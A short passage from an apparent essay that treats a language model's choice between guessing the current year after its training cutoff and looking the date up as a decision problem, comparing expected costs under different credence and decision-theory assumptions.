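| Response | Chance that the answer is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The year after the cutoff | 40% | 4 minutes |
| One of the two years after the cutoff | 15% | 2.5 minutes |
| Looking the date up in 5 seconds | 0% | 5 seconds |
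| Looking the date up in 3 minutes | 0% | 3 minutes |

The quick search is clearly best. If the only available search takes three minutes, the model should give the range unless the user needs a single year, in which case it should still search.

All four combinations of credences and decision theory lead to the same choices here because the deployment history is known. They can lead to different choices when the deployment's length is uncertain. Suppose the model can either assume that it is in its first 12 months, which loses L if it is wrong, or look the date up at a loss of 0.4 × L. Assuming an early date without checking is equivalent to buying the ticket at a price of 0.6. A causal thirder thinks it has a 1/2 chance of being wrong, so it checks. A causal halfer puts the chance at 1/3 and doesn't check. With one such run a month, the halfer loses 2.4 × L more than the thirder on average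 over the deployment.

Overconfidence about the cutoff year does more damage. In the four-year example, a model that is 97 percent confident of that year will look up the date only if the search takes less than 3 percent of L, which is 18 seconds when a wrong year wastes ten minutes. It will therefore skip a 30-second search, even though its guess is wrong in 90 percent of runs and wastes nine minutes on average.
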